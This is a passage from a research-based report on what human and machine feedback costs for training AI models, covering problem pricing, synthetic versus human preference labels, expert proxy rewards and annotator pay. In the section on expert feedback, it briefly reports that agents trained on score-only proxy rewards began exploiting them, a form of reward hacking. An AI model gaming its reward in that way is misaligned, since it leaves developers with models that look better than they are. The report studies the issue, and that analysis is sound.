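A sound grader is also useless if the problem is too easy or too hard. The training algorithm learns from differences between attempts, and there are none if they all succeed or all fail. Buyers therefore want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one interviewee suggested discarding a problem once the agent solves it about 70% of the time. Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a company that simulates financial work, estimates that problems have to become twice as hard every six to eight months to keep improving leading models. Developers therefore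 have to keep paying for new problems, much as the Atari experiments needed new comparisons as the agent improved.

### Mechanize's argument for expensive problems

Erdil and colleagues worked out what a developer should pay for a problem from the amount of computing that it will use. Their unit is the token, a word or part of a word that a language model processes. In August 2025, an attempt at a demanding problem took about 100,000 tokens. Because this length was growing about fivefold a year, they expected 500,000 a year later. They valued a million tokens at $15, the price that customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, since a developer who trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell that output. One attempt then costs $7.50. DeepSeek had used 64 attempts per problem to train its R1 model, so the cost of one training run is

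500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480

Developers usually reuse problems in research and in later training runs. At 500,000 tokens, five uses cost $2,400 per problem. At 100,000 tokens, they cost $480, close to the minimum of about $500 recommended for 2025.

Problems and computing are complements, so a developer who spends too little on one loses much of the benefit of the other. Someone about to spend $2,400 on computing would gain little by accepting a badly made problem to save a few hundred dollars. Erdil and colleagues concluded that spending on each problem should rise in proportion to the computing it uses. They expected developers to move from cheap contractors and automatic generation to full-time experts who spend months on the work.

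This argument gives a good reason to pay more for problems as computing costs rise, but it doesn't show that the two amounts should be similar. Suppose that a model's performance is proportional to D^a × C^b, where D is spending on problems, C is spending on computing, and a and b measure how much each contributes. With a fixed budget, the best split is D/C = a/b, so equal spending is best only if a equals b. If a is a tenth of b, the developer should pay $240 for a problem that uses $2,400 of computing, even though the two are complements. Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize would profit from higher spending on problems, give no estimate of a and b.

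One critic, in an online discussion of the calculation, agreed with its direction but thought it overstated average spending within a year by perhaps ten times or more. The critic accepted the figure of 320 attempts (64 in each of five runs) but put the cost of a long attempt at 10 cents to $1 instead of $7.50, which brings the total to between $32 and $320. Companies train on many smaller problems that need fewer tokens, and customers could easily pay three times what tokens cost to produce. The critic also expected total spending on environments to stay at about a tenth of spending on the computing used to train on them, because a company can buy more computing from an established industry but can't quickly hire and supervise enough people to make good problems. Barber and Denain's interviewees also found it hard to manage experts and check their work, though they found experts fairly easy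 to hire.

### The forecast and later prices

Erdil and colleagues forecast a price of a few thousand dollars per problem for about August 2026. The top of Barber and Denain's 2026 range only just reaches that level. The range's geometric midpoint is about $630, roughly a quarter of $2,400. On this evidence, the forecast was too high for ordinary problems, though by less than the critic's factor of ten.

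Prices from November 2026 are also mostly below the forecast. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a recording of what a user did in an application, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a complex piece of work. These prices are weak evidence about the forecast because a recording is a different product from a problem with a grader, and American laboratories may pay more.

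Mechanize's working methods suggest that some problems became as expensive as it predicted. If an engineer costs the company $250,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, a problem that takes a week of work costs about $5,000 before any profit. The company could hardly sell many such problems for $2,000 each unless several customers bought the same one. The critic thought developers were more likely to pay such prices for some high-quality problems than for typical ones, which fits the later evidence better than Mechanize's forecast does.

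### Spending on people beside spending on computing

willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts total spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year. Reported figures for single companies make this plausible. In 2026, Mercor reached an annual rate of $2 billion, Handshake passed $1 billion and micro1 reached $500 million. With Surge's revenue from 2024, that makes $4.7 billion before counting Scale and dozens of smaller firms. But companies calculate an annual rate by multiplying up a good recent month or quarter. Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million.

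The $7 billion excludes people whom developers employ directly. OpenAI is building its own human data team, partly to avoid suppliers' margins, and xAI has advertised for tutors since it was founded. Figures for China are particularly uncertain. Z Finance puts the country's core budget for advanced data at one to two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a *Forbes* report that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies alone. The two estimates probably cover different kinds of data.

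Barber and Denain compared the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year with the $19 billion or so that OpenAI expected to spend on research computing in 2026. They concluded that computing would far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. Anthropic's later filing for a stock-market listing allows a comparison within one company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. At that pace, $1 billion for environments would be about 8% of the annual computing bill. Anthropic may also have spent much less than it discussed. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investor Wing VC, estimates its spending on environments for coding and computer use at tens of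 millions of dollars a year and projects three- to fivefold growth.

OpenAI also expects to spend far more on training models than on acquiring data. It has raised its planned spending on model training in 2026 to $32 billion, The Decoder reports. It forecast internally that acquiring training data would cost $500 million in one year and less after that, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. OpenAI's planned training spending and a year of Anthropic's research computing total about $44 billion, more than six times the estimate for all outside data suppliers.

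Some people in the industry expect the gap to close. willdepue argues that data and computing matter equally and predicts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. This has the same problem as Mechanize's argument, because two inputs can both be essential without deserving equal budgets. Recent growth also doesn't show data catching up. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, and planned to spend about three and a half times as much in 2026.

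All these budgets belong to companies that develop general models. Someone who adapts an existing model to one narrow task needs far less computing, but experts don't charge less when the training run is small. If the 600 examples for SkyRL-SQL had cost $10 each instead of $100, the human work would still have come to $6,000, compared with $360 for computing. Zhu and Kang's conclusion is therefore probably wrong for the industry as a whole, but it may well be right for the narrow systems in Hubinger's proposal, at least where the feedback has to come from experts.

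## The view that machines can supply most of the labels

When expert feedback costs more than computing, a developer can have a language model make the comparisons. In recent experiments, each machine label cost about two cents at most, and often a small fraction of a cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, advise developers to start with machine-made data and to pay for human data only where it can improve the result enough to justify the price. If they are right, the term n·k·t·w in the cost equation falls to nearly zero, and most of the remaining human cost is set-up and checking.

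### How a model makes a comparison

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with the usual method, which relies on human feedback. They gave a labelling model instructions, a text and two candidate answers, followed by a line to complete with "1" or "2". They then scaled the probabilities that the model gave to the two numbers so that they added up to 100%. A label could therefore express a weak preference, such as 60% for the first answer, and the reward model learned to predict that percentage.

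The order in which a model sees two answers can bias its choice. When the researchers swapped two summaries, the largest of their three labelling models chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. To offset this, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a model gives answer A 80% when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 65% for A.

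Better instructions helped a little. With a one-line instruction, the largest model agreed with human annotators on 76.1% of pairs of summaries. Agreement rose to 78.0% when the instructions defined a good summary in detail and asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing. Worked examples didn't help with summaries, and eight of them reduced agreement to 69.8%. Model size mattered much more. With the best instructions, the middle-sized model reached 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%.

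Developers can also ask a model the same question many times and combine the votes. Banerjee and colleagues took the majority of 32 votes on each pair, with the answers in random order. On average, about 90% of the votes matched the majority, so the labels were stable, but a model with a consistent bias can give the same wrong answer 32 times. Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 sampled explanations lowered agreement with people to between 72.8% and 76.2%, perhaps because random sampling produced worse explanations.

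Lee and colleagues also trained an agent without a reward model. The labelling model instead scored each of the agent's answers from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred this agent's summaries 60% of the time over those of an agent trained through a reward model with a labeller of the same size. Direct scoring leaves no reward model to become outdated, which was the problem that forced the Atari researchers to keep paying annotators. But the developer has to run the labelling model on every answer, and so pays for computing instead of annotators.

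### Early prices and early failures

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The machine figure covers two requests to GPT-4, one for each order of the two texts being compared, with about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output per request. For the human figure, they applied the list price of Google's labelling service, about 11 cents per 50 words, to the 304 words an annotator would have to read. They did not include the cost of training annotators or setting up either system.

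The cheaper machine labels produced agents about as good as those trained on human labels. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the agent trained on machine labels to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the agent trained on human labels. On helpful conversation the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test, evaluators judged 88% of the machine-trained agent's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-trained agent's.

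The model's 78% agreement with human annotators does not show that it judged summaries as well as people do, even though it is slightly above the 73–77% measured between people. Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs of summaries where the original annotator had felt highly confident, and those pairs are presumably easier. Reward models trained on human labels also predicted new human preferences better than those trained on machine labels, by 79.3% to 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% to 67.8% on helpfulness. The evidence for machine labels is therefore that the final agents did as well, not that the labels were equally accurate.

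*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found a larger price difference and a more serious problem. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, had GPT-3.5 rank nine answers to each prompt, which meant 36 pairs. Their improved labelling method cost about ¥0.35 (5 US cents) per prompt, or about ¥0.01 per pair. Human labelling with three annotators cost ¥6.3 per pair, which would come to ¥227 for 36 pairs, although the paper gives a total of about ¥150. Human labelling therefore cost between 400 and 650 times as much.

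With simple instructions, however, GPT-3.5's labels were accurate on only some kinds of work. They matched human judgements on 78% of pairs for open questions, 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions. Guessing would have matched about 50%. GPT-3.5 tended to prefer detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong. The agent trained on these labels beat the original model in 58% of human comparisons, but the share of answers that evaluators found satisfactory fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, a loss of 11 answers on the 240 test prompts. The agent's average score on four standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics also fell, from 47 to 39.

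Li and colleagues repaired much of the damage by giving the labelling model the correct answers. The model checked each response against the correct answer, ranked correct responses above wrong ones, and then compared the reasoning of the correct ones. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice, while the cost per prompt rose by only ¥0.03. The share of satisfactory answers reached 65.0%, slightly above the original model's. Public datasets usually include the correct answers this method needs, but for private data Li and colleagues suggest having people write them in advance.

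GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so its 48% is a poor guide to labelling in 2026. Prices have also fallen. At the rates that Banerjee and colleagues used for an open model, the two requests that cost Lee and colleagues $0.06 would cost about $0.0006. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives actual costs for a simpler job, deciding whether TikTok comments contain hate speech. People charged 8.3 cents per label, while GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

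### The same budget spent on people or machines

Earlier studies usually compared equal numbers of human and machine labels, which ignores the main advantage of machine labels, their lower price. Banerjee and colleagues compared labels bought with equal amounts of money. They trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on two tasks: answering users helpfully and summarising forum posts. They spent $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 on each kind of data, and added a $13,000 budget for human data alone.

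To make each synthetic pair, a small model wrote a request or a forum post in the voice of a randomly chosen person, then wrote two answers. A larger model voted 32 times to choose between them. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, while the team estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

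Almost all the money for synthetic data went on judging. For helpfulness, writing the conversations cost $16 and choosing between the answers cost $1,053. Each vote cost about 0.03 cents. Since most votes agreed with the majority, a developer could probably cut the bill considerably by using far fewer votes.

Each agent first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then trained on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The team measured each agent's win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which a scoring model rated the agent's answer higher than a reference answer. They ran every combination twice.

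Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and within the first $100 for summaries. After that, the win rate levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 88% to 79% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The likely reason is that one small model wrote all the examples and another model labelled them, so further examples added little new.

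By contrast, agents trained on HelpSteer3, the best human dataset, stayed close to their starting level of helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. According to the paper's abstract, human data needs roughly a hundred times the budget to catch up, but $13,000 is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data did well. The team tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well below $13,000.

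On summaries, human data never caught up. Qwen even got worse before it improved:

| Human examples | Cost at $1.30 each | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 153 | $200 | 23% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 307 | $400 | 21% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 45% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

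Qwen needed about 6,000 human examples to regain its starting level. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The other two models could hardly summarise at the start, so they had no such skill to lose. A developer who collects a few hundred comparisons for a narrow task that a model already does fairly well may therefore make the model worse at it.

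The source of the human data also mattered. Agents trained on a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes performed worse than before training. Votes depend on humor and visibility as well as usefulness, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Filtering by subject and removing repeated posts did not fix this.

Splitting the money between the two sources didn't help either. When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data, Llama won 52% to 56% of comparisons on summaries, compared with 72% with synthetic data alone and 59% with human data alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from adding machine labels to human ones. But neither experiment involved choosing the pairs that would benefit most from a human judgement. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method for choosing them, called HyPER. It predicts how well a reward model would perform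 with different divisions of the comparisons between people and machines, then picks the best division. Its developers tested reward models and the selection of the best of several answers, but left reinforcement learning for later work.

### Where the $1.30 comes from

Banerjee and colleagues took the price of a human pair from a project with a different purpose. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 people a total of at least $60,000 to try to make a chatbot behave badly. Banerjee and colleagues divided this sum by the number of conversations, which is 39,000 or 45,000 depending on the version of the dataset. This gives $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation, and they used the lower figure.

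For each conversation in that project, the participant planned an attack, wrote messages for up to about four turns, chose the more harmful of two replies after each turn, and rated how successful the attack was. Most participants earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. If a conversation had four turns, each comparison cost 38 to 48 cents, including the time spent writing messages.

Banerjee and colleagues tested their conclusions at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per comparison, but not at 38 cents. At 38 cents, $1,000 would buy about 2,600 human comparisons, and the price ratio on helpfulness would fall from about 130 to 37. The conclusion about small budgets would probably still hold, since Qwen was still below its starting level on summaries with 3,000 human examples. But the $13,000 dataset would cost only $3,800, so human data would catch up on helpfulness at a much lower price. For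 specialist work, the assumed price could instead be too low, since a comparison costs $105 in the earlier example of specialists who take 30 minutes over each judgement.

Neither side of the comparison includes the cost of engineers. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that engineering and computing raised the cost of their dataset at least tenfold. Synthetic data also takes engineering work. Banerjee and colleagues had to write filters for stray introductions, near-duplicates and answers of unusual length, which removed about half of the raw data. At the salary assumed for a Mechanize engineer, one week of this work costs about $5,000, more than twice the computing cost of all the synthetic summaries.

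### A model scored the results

The result also depends on a scoring model's judgement. To check the model, two of the paper's authors each judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the model 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time, and could easily reach 60% over 50 comparisons. The sample is therefore too small to show that human data would also lose on summaries if human readers did the scoring.

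The instructions may also have favoured the agents trained on synthetic data. Machine judges often prefer longer answers, but Banerjee and colleagues point out that these agents wrote shorter answers than agents trained on human data, so a bias towards length alone can't explain their success. For summaries, however, Banerjee and colleagues told the scoring model to treat conciseness as a requirement and put it before coverage. Agents trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, against 92 for those trained on synthetic data, so they may have lost some comparisons because of this rule.

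A model may also favour agents trained on another model's choices. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared human and machine ratings in an astronomy experiment using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. In the experiment, two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other, while human raters reached only 0.17. A developer who checks one model against another can therefore easily overestimate how well the labels match human judgement. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, where people scored the agents, machine labels did about as well as human labels on both summaries and helpfulness.

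The design also doesn't show whether the labels or the answers caused the difference in results. The human dataset of summaries dates from 2020 and contains many answers by models of that time, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic answers. Since every agent began by imitating the preferred answers, better writing could have improved its results even if the labels were no better. A fairer test of labelling would have people and a model judge the same pairs.

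Finally, both tasks suit machine labelling, because models have seen many summaries and helpful replies, and most readers can judge such texts without special training. The result is good evidence that buyers should try a machine before paying $1.30 for a routine human comparison of two chatbot answers. It is much weaker evidence that machines would label lease reviews or medical advice equally well.

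### When machine labels agree with experts

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) suggests that models can match experts on some specialised judgements. Clinically trained raters assessed how chatbots supported people in distress, and two models agreed with the average of those ratings at κ between 0.63 and 0.72. Ordinary raters agreed poorly with one another, scoring between 0.08 and 0.27 on a related measure. For this kind of work, replacing ordinary raters with a model might improve the labels as well as save money.

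On other tasks, human labels are themselves unreliable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorts chatbots' replies to users who disagree with them. On the hardest distinction, whether the chatbot kept, weakened or dropped its claim, the labelling model agreed with an expert at κ = 0.52, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.54. The model did little worse than a second expert, but neither produced very reliable labels. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports such low agreement on evaluative language that neither human nor machine labels were good enough to train a classifier. It recommends checking machine labels separately for each new task, especially in specialised or subjective fields.

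*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that some disagreement between experts reflects real differences in how they interpret the work. In that case no single label is correct, and using a model that always picks the same side hides a choice the developer ought to make deliberately.

Disagreement between models can show which cases need attention. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that several models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. A developer could accept the unanimous labels and send the rest to people. This saves money, but the human judgements will cost more than average and may need several experts each, because they are mainly on cases where experts often disagree. This approach also misses any mistake that all the models share.

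### Making expert feedback go further

A developer can also have experts train the machine that gives the labels. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks where an expert can judge good work but can't review every attempt. One agent, the small model Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, planned experiments in AI safety research.

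The researchers used a stronger Claude model as the expert, which wrote detailed comments on each piece and scored it. A weaker model, of the same kind as the agent, learned to imitate these reviews and supplied the reward during training. This stand-in for the expert is called a proxy reward. Every few hundred training steps, they collected expert reviews of the agent's latest work and updated the proxy.

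For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on the expert's own scores, using on the order of 100,000 reviews. This raised the story-writing score by 39 points. Of the cheaper methods, using the weaker model without the expert achieved 8% of that gain. With regularly updated reviews, the weaker model achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews, and all of it with 3 times fewer. On experiment plans, the method achieved the full gain with 10 times fewer reviews.

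Much of the benefit came from the written comments. When the proxy learned from the scores alone, the agent began exploiting it within 200 training steps of every update. The proxy did as well with the comments alone as it did with both comments and scores. Turning the comments into a rubric took even fewer reviews, about 3,000 for the stories, but achieved only about 35% of the gain. On experiment plans, the rubric did no better than the weaker model with its original instructions.

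The method could save a lot of money on expert work, but it still needs thousands of reviews. The cheapest successful version for stories began with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. A twentieth of the full 150,000 reviews is about 7,500. If an expert took 15 minutes per review, at $150 an hour plus 40% overhead, 7,500 reviews would cost about $390,000, and the full 150,000 would cost $7.9 million.

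Human experts may also be harder to imitate than a Claude model. Claude's scores varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100 when it regraded the same story, but it was a single reviewer that applied the same instructions every time. Several human experts would bring different standards. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. When they wrote rubrics or selected examples for the proxy's instructions, they found no benefit from choosing which pieces the expert reviewed. Sending the most disputed cases to experts may therefore save less than the agreement figures suggest.

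### What people still have to supply

Machine labelling still requires people to decide what counts as good work. Li and colleagues needed correct answers, and Lee and colleagues needed a definition of a good summary. *Thomson* (2026) describes a system that uses expert annotations both to derive its marking criteria and to test the machine judge. If the experts apply their instructions inconsistently, both the criteria and the test become unreliable. The team therefore recommends starting with a small batch full of difficult cases, revising the instructions where annotators disagree, and having a neutral expert settle any disagreements they can't resolve.

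People also have to check the machine's labels. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, one expert labelled 320 replies and another relabelled 100 of them, for a total of 420 judgements. At three minutes per judgement and $30 an hour plus 40% overhead, a check of this size would cost about $880, or about $44,000 with specialists who cost $105 per judgement. Labelling 100,000 pairs by machine could cost less than a twentieth of the higher figure. One check may not be enough, because Ye and Benton found that the proxy's scores agreed less with the expert's as training continued.

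Developers most need human labels where they have no evidence that a model can judge the work well. Lee and colleagues favour machine labels for ordinary tasks but still consider trained human experts the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased label could do serious harm. Before relying on machine labels for a new task of this kind, a developer has to pay specialists for at least a few hundred judgements.

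## What one human judgement costs

The earlier price of $105 for a specialist's judgement was based on hypothetical figures, but by late 2026 enough prices were public to replace them. Advertised pay ranged from about $12 an hour for simple labelling to $250 for some doctors, a factor of about 20. The time per judgement ranges from under four seconds for a pair of game clips to more than an hour for a pair of professional documents, a factor of about 1,000. The price of a judgement therefore depends more on how long it takes than on the annotator's hourly rate.

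### The parts of the price

For one usable comparison, a buyer pays

price = k·t·w / [(1 − g)·a]

The number of judges (k), the hours each takes (t) and their hourly pay (w) are as in the cost equation. The last factor, a, is the share of judgements that pass review. The supplier's gross margin, g, is the share of the buyer's payment left after the supplier has paid the annotators and its other direct costs. Dividing by 1 − g is equivalent to multiplying by 1 + m if the supplier's margin is the only overhead. In that case, with a 33% margin, the buyer pays 49% more than the annotators receive, because 1 / 0.67 is 1.49.

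Rejected work can change which method is cheapest. *Grana*, the study of robot labelling, found that numerical scores took 1.7 times as long as subtask labels and that reviewers rejected more of the scores. If the buyer pays for rejected work and throws it away, the scores take twice as long as the labels per accepted minute of video.

Bad work that gets past the reviewers costs even more. In the padded Chinese order that Z Finance described, the workers' pay came to $4 to $9 per careful label, before counting the subcontractors' share.

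### Pay by kind of work

Much of the public information on pay comes from Mercor, which uses it to recruit annotators. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, puts average pay at about $31 an hour in early 2026, based on listings on Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed. The guide gives hourly ranges of $12 to $25 for simple work, $25 to $53 for work that needs some subject knowledge, and $75 to $200 or more for experts with professional credentials.

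The lowest band includes ranking a chatbot's answers when the job needs no special knowledge. But Mercor's *What is an AI Trainer?* gives a rate of $25 to $50 an hour for comparing answers and explaining the decisions. A routine comparison could therefore pay from $12 to $50 an hour, depending partly on whether the annotator has to give reasons.

*Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, lists Mercor's advertised rates for professionals as $60 to $150 for lawyers, $60 to $180 for finance experts and $110 to $250 for doctors. The range for doctors matches the one in Mercor's own advert, *Physician Expert Network*. Another Mercor advert, *Healthcare & Clinical Experts*, offers $130 to $180 for specialists in internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology, but its rates start at $50 for projects on running hospitals and clinics.

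| Work | Hourly pay in 2026 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic labelling, ranking everyday answers | $12–25 | Typical range |
| Comparing answers and explaining the choice | $25–50 | Typical range |
| All AI training work | $31 | Average of listings |
| Law | $60–150 | Advertised range |
| Finance | $60–180 | Advertised range |
| Medicine (physicians) | $110–250 | Advertised range |
| All experts at Mercor | $111 | Company's stated average |

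Published figures for Mercor's average hourly pay vary. Fortune (2026) found $86 on the company's website in January, and Dagens PS found $111 later in the year. Brendan Foody, the chief executive, told *Fast Company* the average was around $125. In November, Mercor's home page listed an "average contracted rate" of $90. Pay may have fallen, or the company may have changed what it averages. For example, a mean over contracts can differ a good deal from a mean over hours worked. An hour of a typical Mercor expert's judgement therefore costs between $86 and $125 in pay, and $111 is a reasonable middle figure.

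The headline rates are maximums for particular jobs. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint mentions up to $250 for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet, but also an advert offering a video editor up to $45. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives the highest figure for lawyers, but cautions that such listings don't show how common the work is.

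Expert pay probably won't fall to the level of ordinary labelling, because experts have other ways to earn money. One doctor told *Fast Company* that he earns the same hourly rate at Mercor as he does as a physician. Foody says the laboratories want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in making experts sound scarce, but a shortage would explain why the adverts offer doctors about what they earn elsewhere.

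### The same work on different platforms

Buyers also face large differences between suppliers. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median hourly rate each platform advertised in its public listings. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 open roles stated an hourly rate. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform in a typical category offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

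The widest gap was in a category that combines law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24, a ratio of 12.5. Some of this must come from the mixture of professions, since one platform may be looking for surgeons and another for bookkeepers. But single fields show large gaps too:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
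| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

Country explains part of the spread. When the board included roles worldwide, the widest gap doubled to 25 times, from $12 at Welo Data to $300 at Surge AI. The work also varies within a field, since a "law" role can be anything from a paralegal checking forms to a barrister assessing an argument.

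At these medians, half an hour of legal judgement would cost $10 in pay on one platform and $70.50 on another. The adverts don't show whether the more expensive judgements would train a better reward model. The medians also weight every role equally, regardless of hours worked, so a platform with a few highly paid vacancies can have the highest median in a category while doing little business in it.

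### From the advertised rate to the pay received

Annotators often earn less than the advertised hourly rate once unpaid time is counted. Mercor's salary guide tells applicants to allow two to three hours for onboarding and initial assessments, and Dagens PS found recurring complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests that lead to no work. Someone who spends three unpaid hours on tests and then gets ten paid hours at $31 an hour before the project ends earns about $24 per hour worked.

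Projects often end quickly. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in *The Verge*, which 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) published in Chinese. Mercor paused the first project of one worker, a former content marketer named Katya, after she had worked for two days, and then cancelled it. On a later, similar project, she also had to find requests that the model failed, with the same time limit and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank.

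Some platforms don't pay for tasks that exceed the time limit. A communications expert told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that a client sharply cut the time for each item and that she wasn't paid for items that ran over. The platform also tripled the number of workers on the project. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her final two weeks, and she earned nothing while she waited for new items. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time.

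Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report that a company promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

Some workers do receive the advertised pay. On Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, 23 physicians reported earning $100 to $420 an hour for evaluating AI, with a median of $170. The sample is small and self-selected, but the median falls well within Mercor's advertised range for doctors. Dzieza also acknowledges, in an extract from a feature in Longreads, that fast, lucky workers with the right expertise can make decent money.

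Unpaid work makes the market look more efficient than it is. One of Dzieza's interviewees read his instructions with the time-tracking software turned off, and stopped the clock when he exceeded the time limit. A buyer who estimates t from such records will underestimate how long judgements take. If workers later refuse to work the extra hours unpaid, the price will rise or the quality will fall.

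Time pressure can also change what the buyer receives. A retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail to handle, and her time limit fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. She turned off the tracking software and asked two chatbots for ideas, which the data companies forbid. Her client therefore paid expert rates for work that chatbots had partly done.

### What the buyer pays on top

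Buyers pay more for a judgement than the annotator receives, and Mercor is the only large supplier with good public evidence of how much more. Its first client paid $500 a week for a software developer, who received roughly 70% of that, according to Fortune (2025). Payouts to contractors were still 60–70% of revenue in 2026, according to Sacra's investment research profile, *Mercor*. At those shares, the buyer pays 43–67% more than the annotator receives, so the 40% overhead in the earlier examples was slightly low for Mercor.

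Mercor advertises payouts to contractors of more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. In June 2026 its sales were running at $2 billion a year, which would put the contractors' share at about 73%. This is a rough check, and the two figures may not describe the same month, but they are not evidence of a much larger hidden margin.

茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If those margins applied to annotators' work, an expert who earns $111 an hour would cost the buyer $166 an hour at a 33% margin, $206 at 46% and $252 at 56%. The price could rise much less than this, because Mercor is moving into products such as reinforcement learning environments, which a supplier can sell repeatedly without paying annotators each time. Those sales could raise its average margin even if its markup on experts'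 pay stayed the same.

Suppliers also have costs to cover. Mercor interviews applicants with AI, checks their credentials and monitors their work. Foody claims that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). A laboratory that hired annotators directly would avoid paying the supplier's profit but would have to do much of this vetting and monitoring itself.

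Competition might eventually lower margins, but demand was still growing quickly in 2026. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was 70% higher than in all of 2025. 茄子's summary of the article understates the growth by mistakenly giving it as 70% from a year earlier.

### How long a judgement takes

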